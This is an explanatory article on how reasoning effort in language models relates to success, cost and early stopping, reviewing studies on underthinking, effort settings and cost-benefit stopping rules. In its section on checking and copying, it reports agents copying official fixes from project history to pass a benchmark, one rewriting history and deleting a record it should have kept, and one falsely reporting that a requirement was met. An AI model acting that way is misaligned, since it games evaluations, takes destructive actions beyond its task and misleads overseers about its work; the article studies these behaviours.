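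The team then had two copies of Gemini take turns proposing moves, with a shared memory. Performance got worse, with trouble starting at four disks, but token use stayed high. In most trials the two copies made legal moves back and forth without making progress. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the pair judged the puzzle solvable. The exchange may instead have continued simply because neither copy broke a rule. Either way, the fall in effort isn't a fixed response to the puzzle's difficulty, because it disappeared when two copies of the same model took turns.

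Gemini did much better on River Crossing when it was tested only on solvable puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but that puzzle is simple despite its size. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same round trip until everyone has crossed. The puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were harder and have few valid solutions. Gemini had its lowest success rates on these and used the most tokens on them, so it worked more on short puzzles that it found difficult.

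All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they collapsed don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Long traces that abandon good ideas

A model can also keep writing but abandon promising lines of reasoning before following them through. In January 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied mainly two open models, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

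To count the lines of reasoning, or "thoughts", in a response, the researchers first read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that tend to mark a change of direction, such as "alternatively". They then had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, find these expressions in each response and judge whether each one marked a real change of approach. They divided the response into thoughts at the real changes.

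Wrong answers used 225% more tokens on average than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. In two conventional models without long reasoning, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. The paper attributes the extra tokens to the switching between thoughts, but harder problems may again explain the longer wrong answers, since its results show that thoughts and tokens both increase in number with difficulty.

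A model that switches often between thoughts may be dropping good ideas, or it may have no good ideas to pursue. "Thoughts Are All Over the Place" tried to separate these two cases. Two models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) were given each thought, along with the problem and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. If either model was fully confident that it could, the thought counted as correct. By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often near the beginning.

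In one example, QwQ went through 25 thoughts on a problem about two equations. In the first, it recognised that they described ellipses, which was a workable start. It moved on after 411 tokens, wrote another 7,270 and finished with a guess. Wang, Liu and colleagues turn this into a score. For each wrong response, let *T* be the total number of tokens and *F* the number up to the end of the first correct thought. Then

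underthinking score = 1 − *F*/*T*

For the ellipse problem, the score is 1 − 411/7,681 ≈ 0.95. A response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model had nothing worth pursuing. The score for a whole test is the average over the wrong responses. On the 2024 AIME competition, the score was 65% for QwQ and 37% for R1, but R1 had the higher score on the hardest problems of another mathematics test. R1 was the more accurate model in both cases.

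The 70% figure is probably too high. The team tested its method on 90 thoughts with known outcomes, and it wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If a response contains six thoughts, all bad, and each has an independent 18% chance of being accepted, the method will accept at least one about 70% of the time. With 25 bad thoughts, it will almost certainly accept at least one. The mistakes may not be independent, so this calculation only shows how easily such a method can wrongly find a good idea in a long trace. The judges were also given the correct answer, which the model that dropped the idea did not have.

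Changing how the model generates text provides better evidence. Before a language model picks a token, it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each new thought, which cuts the odds of such a word to about a twentieth. The model's weights stay the same, and the penalty contains no information about the problem. The team chose the penalty's size and duration on older AIME problems and generated 32 responses to each test question.

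| Model | Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Penalizing changes of direction led the same models to solve more of the same problems, so at least some of their failures were avoidable. But the penalty eliminated only about 9% of QwQ's failures on AIME and 4% of R1's, far less than one would expect if most wrong answers came from dropping a good idea. A better method might eliminate more, since the penalty discourages sensible changes of direction as well as hasty ones.

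A prompt that told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway only slightly reduced its switching between ideas, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The prompt also told R1 to keep its responses brief, so these results don't isolate the effect of asking for persistence.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) tries to discourage only hasty switches between lines of thought. When it detects words that signal a switch, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps rates the thought that has just ended. If the rating is above 0.7, the system deletes the switch, returns to the end of the old thought and inserts a message saying that the idea looks promising and deserves more work. It does this at most three times per problem.

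The length of a trace is a poor measure of its depth, as one of their examples shows. R1 produced a trace of roughly 11,000 tokens containing 74 separate thoughts, each around 150 tokens long, and never stayed with an idea for more than a few lines. The gpt-oss-120b response that ended in a "placeholder" also had a long trace that did not reach a solution.

The reported gains are large. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B (a later version of the model in the earlier study) improved from 79.5% to 86.7%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the switching penalty and 29.0% with a prompt that asked it to explore ideas thoroughly. Average response length on AIME 2024 fell for four of the five models, so the improvement didn't come from writing more.

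These results depend heavily on the exact threshold, however. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
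| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

If the method works by rescuing good ideas, a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 should do nearly as well as 0.70. But at those thresholds the benefit almost disappears, and three of the five models do worse than with no intervention. Chance seems a likelier explanation than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that choosing the right threshold is crucial. AIME has 30 problems, and every score in the three threshold columns equals a whole number of problems out of 30. A single run would always produce such scores, but averages over 32 responses per problem, which the paper says it reports, would be unlikely to. If each of these scores comes from a single run, the difference between 79.5% and 86.7% is about two problems.

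Their comparison with a version that prompted the model to persist at every switch is more useful. With this version, still limited to three prompts per problem, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. This doesn't support the idea that persistence helps regardless of what the model is working on. Presumably many of the ideas a model drops are not worth pursuing, so it would need to identify the ones that are.

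### Failed attempts that run long

People also give up on problems that are too hard for them. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) argues that the shrinking traces in the Apple study are the same phenomenon. It draws on a 1966 experiment in which Kahneman and Beatty measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, as they held strings of digits in memory. The pupils widened as the strings got longer, up to about seven digits, and then narrowed. The paper compares this to the rise and fall in reasoning tokens and calls both declines a rational withdrawal of effort.

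The argument rests on the similar shapes of two curves, but many processes produce a curve that rises and then falls. For example, a simple cost-benefit model predicts one without any overload. The paper presents no new data, and it relies on Lawsen's reply as a serious critique of the Apple study.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed public data on people and six open-weight reasoning models attempting the same problems, and found a difference between the two groups. The models were R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and the two gpt-oss models. The main task, H-ARC, consists of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule and use it to fill in a grid.

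Problems that took people longer also tended to draw longer traces from the models, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). The question was then which attempts at the same problem ran long. Comparing attempts item by item removes much of the confusion between difficulty and length that affects simple comparisons of right and wrong answers. Wang fitted the equation

log(duration) = *b* × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + an adjustment for each item

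where duration is seconds for people and reasoning tokens for models. A positive *b* means that successful attempts last longer than failed ones on the same item. For people, *b* was +0.24, so successful attempts lasted about 27% longer. For the models it was −0.27, so successful traces were about 24% shorter.

In a joint analysis, the difference between the two values of *b* was −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since *b* is a logarithm, this means the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for the models as for people. The pattern was similar on INTUIT, a set of short questions about physical and social situations, where the difference was −0.41.

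Among failed H-ARC attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. This suggests that some people stopped after doing very little, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed traces contained more hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. A model that keeps searching until it has an answer it accepts will naturally produce shorter traces when it succeeds and longer ones when it fails.

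The results were different on the third task, Cortes, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about relations between things. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups (+0.42 and +0.31). In the joint analysis, on the 58 items both groups had attempted, the figure for models fell to −0.50. That analysis uses the same adjustment for each item in both groups, and the much larger human sample mostly determines the adjustment. Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so the result depends on a handful of traces. The safest conclusion is that Cortes doesn't show whether models' failed attempts are longer than their successful ones.

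Even on H-ARC, the data contain only one trace per model and problem. When Wang compares successful and failed traces on a puzzle, they come from different models, for example a failure by R1 and a success by gpt-oss-120b. The study therefore can't show whether R1's failures on a given puzzle are longer than its own successes on it. Most of these puzzles were also far too hard for the models. QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong, and R1 got 237 of 298. Long failed traces on such problems may reflect inability, and some models do keep reasoning on problems they can't solve.

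These long failures are consistent with the shrinking traces in the Apple study, because failed attempts at a given puzzle can be longer than successful ones even if the average trace gets shorter as puzzles get larger. They also fit the underthinking results, in which wrong answers were several times as long as right ones. But they are evidence against a general claim that models fail because they stop early.

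### Which kinds of early stopping have support

Premature switching is the only kind of early stopping with direct experimental support, and the effect is small. It appears in QwQ, R1 and a model distilled from R1, mostly on competition mathematics. These models solved more problems when an intervention kept them on a line of thought for longer, which fits the definition of insufficient effort because they were able to solve some problems they had failed. The problem was how they used their tokens, so more tokens alone might not have fixed it.

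The evidence that models end the whole trace too soon is weaker. R1 gave up on many of the radio puzzles, but no one tested whether it would have solved them by continuing. On the Apple puzzles, the reasoning traces of several early-2025 models did shrink. In the Tower of Hanoi, this may be partly because the models avoid writing out thousands of moves or leave them for the answer. The failures at around eight disks persisted even when the procedure was supplied or the task was divided into short requests, so a more likely cause of those failures is that the models can't carry out a long procedure without error. For 2026 models, the main evidence so far points the other way, since failed attempts at the mostly unsolved mathematical problems from the first section were longer than successful ones.

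Wang proposes an experiment that would better separate the cases. The experimenter would randomly assign different token budgets to the same model and problem, draw several responses at each budget, and measure how often they are right. The results would approximate the success curve. But the model may stop before using a larger budget, so the experimenter would also have to make it keep going.

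## What reasoning-effort settings change

Effort settings come close to the experiment Wang proposed, since the model, problem and budget stay the same and only the requested effort changes. The match isn't exact, because an effort level doesn't specify a number of tokens and can also change what a model does.

### Eight models at several levels

Sun and colleagues tested eight models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of their four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions, four attempts each), need only a single response per attempt. The other two test agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and the 44 tasks taken from SWE-Bench Pro involve repairing real software projects. Each model tried each agent task once at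 each effort level.

The table compares five of the models' success rates at low effort and at the highest level tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version, explained below.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
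| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 65.3% → 87.9% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |

Most of these rates rise with effort. The AIME results are fairly strong evidence that most of Luna's failures at low were cases of insufficient effort, although the user had asked for low effort. Luna failed 24.3% of its attempts at low and 3.3% at xhigh. If someone reran each failed low-effort attempt at xhigh, only about 14% (3.3/24.3) of the reruns would fail, even if every xhigh failure fell on a problem that Luna always failed at low.

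### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high

A model's average score can rise at a higher effort level even though the model fails some tasks it solved at a lower level. Sun and colleagues call these tasks the regression set.

All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Inkling gained 21 science questions and lost five when it went from low to medium, and it failed all four attempts at each of those five.

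Some losses would occur even if effort made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 89 tasks at either effort level, and tries each task once per level. The chance that it solves a given task at the lower level and fails it at the higher one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so it would lose about eight tasks and, by the same calculation, gain about eight others. Chance alone could easily produce Sol's eight losses and five gains (a sign test gives *p* ≈ 0.58).

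The team acknowledges this and describes the losses as observed reversals, not established decreases in ability. As a check, they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and xhigh, but the team reports that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance here too. Chance can still produce reversals with four runs per level. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run at both levels, it will solve the task at least once in four runs 59% of the time, and it will go from "solved" to "lost" 24% of the time.

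The regression sets therefore show that when a user raises the effort, the model may fail on a problem it would have solved at a lower setting, but they don't establish that the higher setting caused the failure.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of real harm. The study compared six models at their lightest setting and at high effort on teamwork tasks, running each test three times and scoring only tasks that the model could solve alone. At high effort, five models improved by 2.7 to 5.7 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro got worse on 36 tasks and better on 18 (*p* = 0.02). One such result among six models could still be luck, but all six did worse on tasks in which a teammate pushes for a poor deal, with 46 tasks worse and 20 better (*p* = 0.002). The models gave in more often at high effort. On tasks like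 these, success appears to fall as the setting rises.

At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell most on tasks where something needs doing but nobody has asked for it, such as helping a struggling colleague. Its success rate on these dropped from 52% to 27%. The model wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace and missed what needed doing.

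Extra thinking may also not help when the model mainly needs more information. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, cites a test by the company FutureSearch on more than 150 web research tasks. In that test, three of four leading models did no better, or did worse, at higher effort.

### What the extra tokens buy

To measure the cost of effort separately from its benefits, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Typical increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5 times for Sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5 from low to xhigh.

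Longer reasoning explains only part of this. Each call to the model includes the agent's growing record of commands and results, and the user pays for that input. On tasks that were always solved in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low and 28.4 at xhigh. The average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, with input charges rising from $0.17 to $0.60. When the team also counted the user's waiting time, valued at the average US hourly wage, the cost at xhigh was $4.62.

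Turning reasoning off can be expensive. On tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Presumably it took more steps because it used trial and error where a little planning would have been enough.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, where they ran Kimi K3 on four sets of agent tasks. Going from no reasoning to low slightly improved the success rate and saved 1.48 million tokens. Going from low to high used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to max used 0.80 million more with no measurable improvement.

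They also found that, between low and high effort, 69% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change and 27% to failures that became successes. Between high and max, the shares were 81% and 12%. Using extra tokens on a task whose outcome doesn't change isn't necessarily a mistake, since neither the user nor the model can reliably predict which tasks will need them. The extra reasoning wasn't mostly padding, either. Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max as at low, and a second model that checked the transcripts for removable text judged 66% of the tokens at max useful.

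### More checking and more copying

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed. In the original version, an agent could search the project's history and find the official solution, which Sun and colleagues call the reference fix. Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

In one run at xhigh, Sol first worked on the fault. It then searched the history, found the official repair, replaced its own file with the official one and confirmed that the two matched exactly. With reasoning turned off, it repaired the same fault from the description and the code. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run cost 5.3 times as much.

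To close the leak, the team removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Sol's results changed as follows:

| SWE-Bench Pro version | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Higher effort seems to make Sol a better programmer in the original version, but it makes almost no difference in the corrected one. After the correction, the solve rates of all eight models at their highest setting fell by 11 to 30 percentage points. Some of the lost successes may have come from legitimate uses of the internet, which the correction also blocked. But Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at xhigh effort, compared with 9.1% at low.

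Higher effort can lead to more shortcuts, because an agent that keeps working has more time to find a copy of the answer, and a benchmark that scores only the result will count the copy as a better solution. Shortcuts don't explain every gain from effort, since Kimi K3 and Inkling improved a good deal even on the corrected tasks. However, these gains are uncertain because they come from 44 tasks with one run each.

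The other main change was that models did more checking at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of agent runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both its lowest and highest labelled settings, its checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run. On tasks it failed at both, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, all eight models checked more at higher effort, whether they passed at both levels or failed at both.

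More checks don't help if they test the wrong thing. On a DNA sequence design task, Sol's highest-effort run reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test found that it didn't, while the low-effort run passed. On a task to remove sensitive data from a project, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at max effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. Its lower-effort run passed.

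### Retrying only after a failure

If low effort is enough for some tasks and not for others, a user could start low and raise the effort only when an attempt fails. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. The model makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level, and if an outside check finds the result incorrect, the model makes one fresh attempt at its highest level.

Laddering did at least as well as a single attempt at the highest level for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 improved from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. The median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. But because a failed first attempt also costs money, four of the eight models cost more with laddering on Terminal-Bench, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88.3% more.

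The success rates are less impressive than they sound. The team calculated them from existing runs, counting a task as solved if either the low or the high attempt had passed. This gives laddering two tries while the fixed setting gets one, and means laddering can never do worse than the high attempt alone.

A fairer comparison gives every policy a second try. The team made this comparison with the repeated DeepSWE runs. The table gives the share of tasks solved when the model has one attempt and, if that fails, one retry:

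| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Two attempts at xhigh beat laddering for every model, but they cost more. With Claude Sonnet 5, two xhigh attempts cost $17.61 per task, compared with $10.99 for laddering.

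This table is also some of the best evidence of insufficient effort. The first two policies both start with a low-effort attempt and allow one retry, so the extra successes in the second column come from the higher setting, not from the retry itself. The figures imply that after Luna fails at low, a second attempt at low would succeed at most about 1.4% of the time, while an attempt at xhigh would succeed about 56% of the time. The extra effort added less than five points for GLM-5.2, whose lower setting here was already high.

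Like other kinds of retrying, laddering needs a reliable way to check the answer, and a user who asks for an analysis of a contract usually doesn't have one. So the team also tried self-routing, in which the model reads the task description and picks an effort level. The team told it to choose the lowest level that would still let it solve the task, and not to attempt the task yet. Self-routing did not consistently do better than choosing levels at random.

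A likely reason is that a task's description often doesn't reveal where the difficulty lies. A bug that sounds trivial may involve three other files. In laddering, the failed check provides information that a model doesn't have before it starts. The test was also hard for self-routing, because most of the models chose at low effort and couldn't explore the task first. Adaptive thinking lets a model use what it learns during the task, since it can keep reasoning when it runs into trouble. The result shows that models are poor at estimating the necessary effort in advance, but it doesn't show how well they adjust their effort as they work.

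### Settings that change whether the model reasons at all

A level means different things on different models partly because developers train the settings in different ways. Hu and Wang concluded from two gpt-oss models that the setting acts as a ceiling on computation, but Sun and colleagues say that in their eight models it acts like a multiplier.

A ceiling would explain why the gpt-oss models reasoned about arithmetic for about equally long at every level, since raising a limit doesn't affect a model that stops well below it. It would not explain why Sol spent more than four times as much at xhigh on tasks it already solved at low. The two studies have no models in common, and Hu and Wang used much shorter tasks, so "ceiling" probably describes gpt-oss on easy problems but not effort settings in general. Hu and Wang also found that the setting didn't change which kinds of task got the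 most reasoning. At all three levels, the average number of tokens per task type had a correlation of about 0.89 with human response times.

For a model with adaptive thinking, the setting can also change how often it reasons. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 18 dilemmas 40 times at each of five levels. The dilemmas asked for a choice between two values, such as fairness and loyalty, and had no right answer. The model reasoned before answering on this many of the 720 prompts:

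| low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 81 | 157 |

Even at maximum effort, Opus 5 answered without any reasoning 78% of the time. Its choices were about equally consistent at every effort level. The experiment shows that higher effort made reasoning more likely, but not that it made the reasoning deeper. How often the model reasons also depends heavily on the conditions. In another test at maximum effort, with the same dilemmas in Korean and thinking explicitly switched on, it reasoned on 68% of prompts.

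This matters for the success curve. Let *r* be the share of attempts on which a model reasons at a given setting. Let *p*₁ be its chance of success when it reasons and *p*₀ its chance when it doesn't. Then

success rate at that setting = *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem when it reasons and a 5% chance when it doesn't. If it reasoned as rarely as Opus 5 did on the dilemmas, its success rate would be 5% at the low setting and about 24% at max. An evaluator who saw it fail three times out of four at max might conclude that the problem was too hard, even though the model would solve it 90% of the time if it reasoned first.

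Models sometimes skip reasoning on mathematics too, but much less often. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 AIME 2026 problems, five times each with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. The model reasoned on 141 of 150 calls at high effort and 140 of 150 with the setting left out. On one problem, the high-effort calls included one right answer that cost 39 cents and wrong answers that cost about 0.06 cents each, so little that the model can hardly have reasoned at all. With the setting left out, all five calls on that problem gave wrong answers at about the same low price.

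This looks very much like insufficient effort at a high setting. Among attempts with the same model, problem and setting, the one that used a large amount of computation succeeded. A lucky guess is unlikely, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Still, this is a single success on one problem, which Moon chose as an illustration after seeing the results.

Moon's main comparison is a useful check on the other studies because it tested two settings that should be identical. Sonnet 5's default effort is high, and Anthropic says that setting the level to high gives "exactly the same behavior" as leaving it out. Yet calls with the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents on average and those without it cost 7.0, a 15% difference that chance alone doesn't easily explain (the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Accuracy was nearly the same, with 139 and 137 right answers out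 of 150. Moon sent the explicit request first in every pair, so a short-term change in Anthropic's service could explain the difference in cost. A 15% gap between "medium" and "high" would therefore not by itself show that the levels work differently, but Sun and colleagues measured much larger increases, of fourfold and fivefold.

### Why buyers can't judge what effort is worth

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even after receiving it. Car repair is a standard example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs again, the owner still doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. After a restaurant meal, by contrast, the customer at least knows whether it was good.

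Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good. If a model solves a problem at xhigh effort, the user can't tell whether it would also have solved it at low effort. To find out, they would have to pay to run the problem again at low effort, and because results vary between runs, one extra run wouldn't be enough.

Buyers also often pay for reasoning they can't read, so they can't fully check what they receive. *CoIn* (2025) proposes an auditing method in which the provider commits to a coded fingerprint of each hidden token. An auditor can then check a sample of the fingerprints to verify the number of tokens and detect irrelevant filler, without reading the text. This would help with overcharging, but a buyer correctly billed for 30,000 tokens still wouldn't know whether 3,000 would have been enough.

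The problem is less serious for someone with many similar tasks. A company that handles thousands of support requests can run a few hundred at each effort level and compare the success rates. It still won't know whether a particular request needed high effort, but it will know how much high effort helps on average. The test tasks must be hard enough to reveal a difference, though. Saxton ran one model 18 times on two small tests, and the model got full marks at low, medium and high effort.

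### What a later success shows about an earlier failure

If a model fails a problem at low effort and then solves it at high effort without guessing or copying the answer, the problem was within its ability. But these two runs don't show that the extra effort made the difference. A model with a 50% chance of success at both levels would produce this result a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts at each level can distinguish an effect of effort from chance. One success in ten attempts at low effort and nine in ten at high effort would be very unlikely if the chances of success were equal (*p* ≈ 0.001).

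Even a reliable difference in success between high and low effort doesn't show that the low-effort runs ended too soon. At high effort, the model may have succeeded because it opened a file it had ignored at low effort, or because it found the official repair in the project's history. If it copied that repair, its success is no evidence that it could have solved the problem by working longer. Identifying what was missing at low effort requires looking at what the model did differently at high effort.

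A model that fails at the highest setting may also still be able to solve the problem. It may have answered without reasoning, like Opus 5 on most of the dilemmas, or reasoned at length but read too little, like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The test may also be wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got 29 of 31 operations right on a software task and failed the same two at all five effort levels. The researchers traced the failures to two errors in their checking program, and after they fixed these, the model scored 31 out of 31 at every level.

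## Low effort as a tradeoff between success and cost

Reasoning takes time and money, so a model that stops with most of its budget unused has not necessarily made a mistake. Stopping early is sensible if more tokens are unlikely to change the outcome, or if the outcome matters little.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of this choice in 1991, long before language models existed. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate its central formula. Let *b* be an agent's current beliefs and *a* an action it could take, such as giving a particular answer. A computation *k*, such as checking a step, may change the beliefs to *b*′. If *U* measures how good the result of an action is, the value of the computation is

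VOC(*k*, *b*) = E[ max over *a*′ of E(*U*(*a*′) | *b*′) − max over *a* of E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) ] − cost(*k*)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the expected value of the best action now. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

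Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and each token costs $0.00001. A model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and a 2,000-token check would raise that to 75%. The check adds $0.15 in expected value and costs $0.02, so it is worth doing. If the answer is already 95% likely to be right and the same check would raise that to 96%, the check adds only $0.01, so the model should answer without it.

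The model can't apply the rule one token at a time, because a single token almost never changes the best answer but always uses compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the benefit of performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the compute the whole sequence uses. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that finding the best sequence is intractable, but approximations can still help. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes planning programs that choose computations by their immediate benefit alone and still outperform programs that don't weigh the value of their computations.

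Cognitive scientists, including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, have used the same idea to explain how people divide their mental effort. Their approach, called resource-rational analysis, treats thinking as something to optimise by weighing its benefits against the resources it uses. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes recent attempts to extend this approach to training language models.

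### An illustrative stopping rule

The following rule is only an illustration, and no one has shown that a real model follows it. Let the chance of success after *n* tokens be

*p*(*n*) = 1 − exp(−*n*/*T*)

where *T* is larger for harder problems. After *T* tokens the chance of success is about 63%. If a right answer is worth 1 and each token costs *c*, the net value of *n* tokens is

1 − exp(−*n*/*T*) − *cn*

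Another token is worth its cost as long as (1/*T*) exp(−*n*/*T*) is greater than *c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the best length:

*n*\* = *T* ln(1/(*cT*))

Once *cT* reaches 1, even the first token costs more than it adds, and the best length is zero. A model that stops at the best length succeeds with probability 1 − *cT*. With *c* = 0.00001, the rule gives these results:

| Difficulty *T* | Best length (tokens) | Chance of success |
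|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | 90% |
| 36,800 | 36,800 | 63% |
| 80,000 | 17,900 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0% |

The best length rises with difficulty, peaks at about 36,800 tokens and then falls.

A model's effort can count as insufficient even when it follows this rule. On the problem with *T* = 80,000, a model with a budget of 300,000 tokens would stop at 17,900 and usually fail. Using the whole budget would raise its success rate to about 98%, but it would cost three times as much as a right answer is worth.

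The rule also assumes that the model can't detect when it has found the right answer. With this success curve, a model that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding on the next token however long it has worked. If a proof checker could confirm a correct answer, the best policy at this price would be to work until the model succeeded if *T* was below 100,000, and not to start otherwise. Average effort would then rise steadily with difficulty until *T* reached 100,000, where it would drop to zero.

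The shrinking reasoning traces in *The Illusion of Thinking* are therefore what we could expect from a model that weighs its chance of success against the effort required. They are weak evidence that any model makes this tradeoff, because a model that had no other approaches to try, or had learned to write short traces for unfamiliar problems, could produce the same curve.

A better test is to change the value of a right answer from 1 to *V*, which changes the best length to *T* ln(*V*/(*cT*)). Doubling the value raises the best length from 23,000 to 30,000 tokens when *T* is 10,000, and from 17,900 to 73,300 when *T* is 80,000. A model that weighs costs should work longer when a right answer is worth more, especially on hard problems.

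### How people adjust their effort

People seem to adjust their effort to both the difficulty and the importance of a task. The psychologist Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory assumes that people avoid wasting effort. They put in only as much as a task seems to require, so they try harder as tasks get more difficult. Their effort drops sharply when success seems impossible or would take more effort than it is worth. The importance of success determines the most effort they are willing to make. According to *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025), more than 150 published studies support the theory's basic predictions.

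These studies measure effort through changes in the heart and circulation, such as a rise in systolic blood pressure. In some of Gendolla's experiments, people watched a happy or sad film and then did an attention or memory task. On easy tasks the sad group showed the stronger response, apparently because the task seemed harder to them. On difficult tasks the happy group showed the stronger response, because the sad group had already begun to give up. Both groups showed little effort on a task that was obviously impossible.

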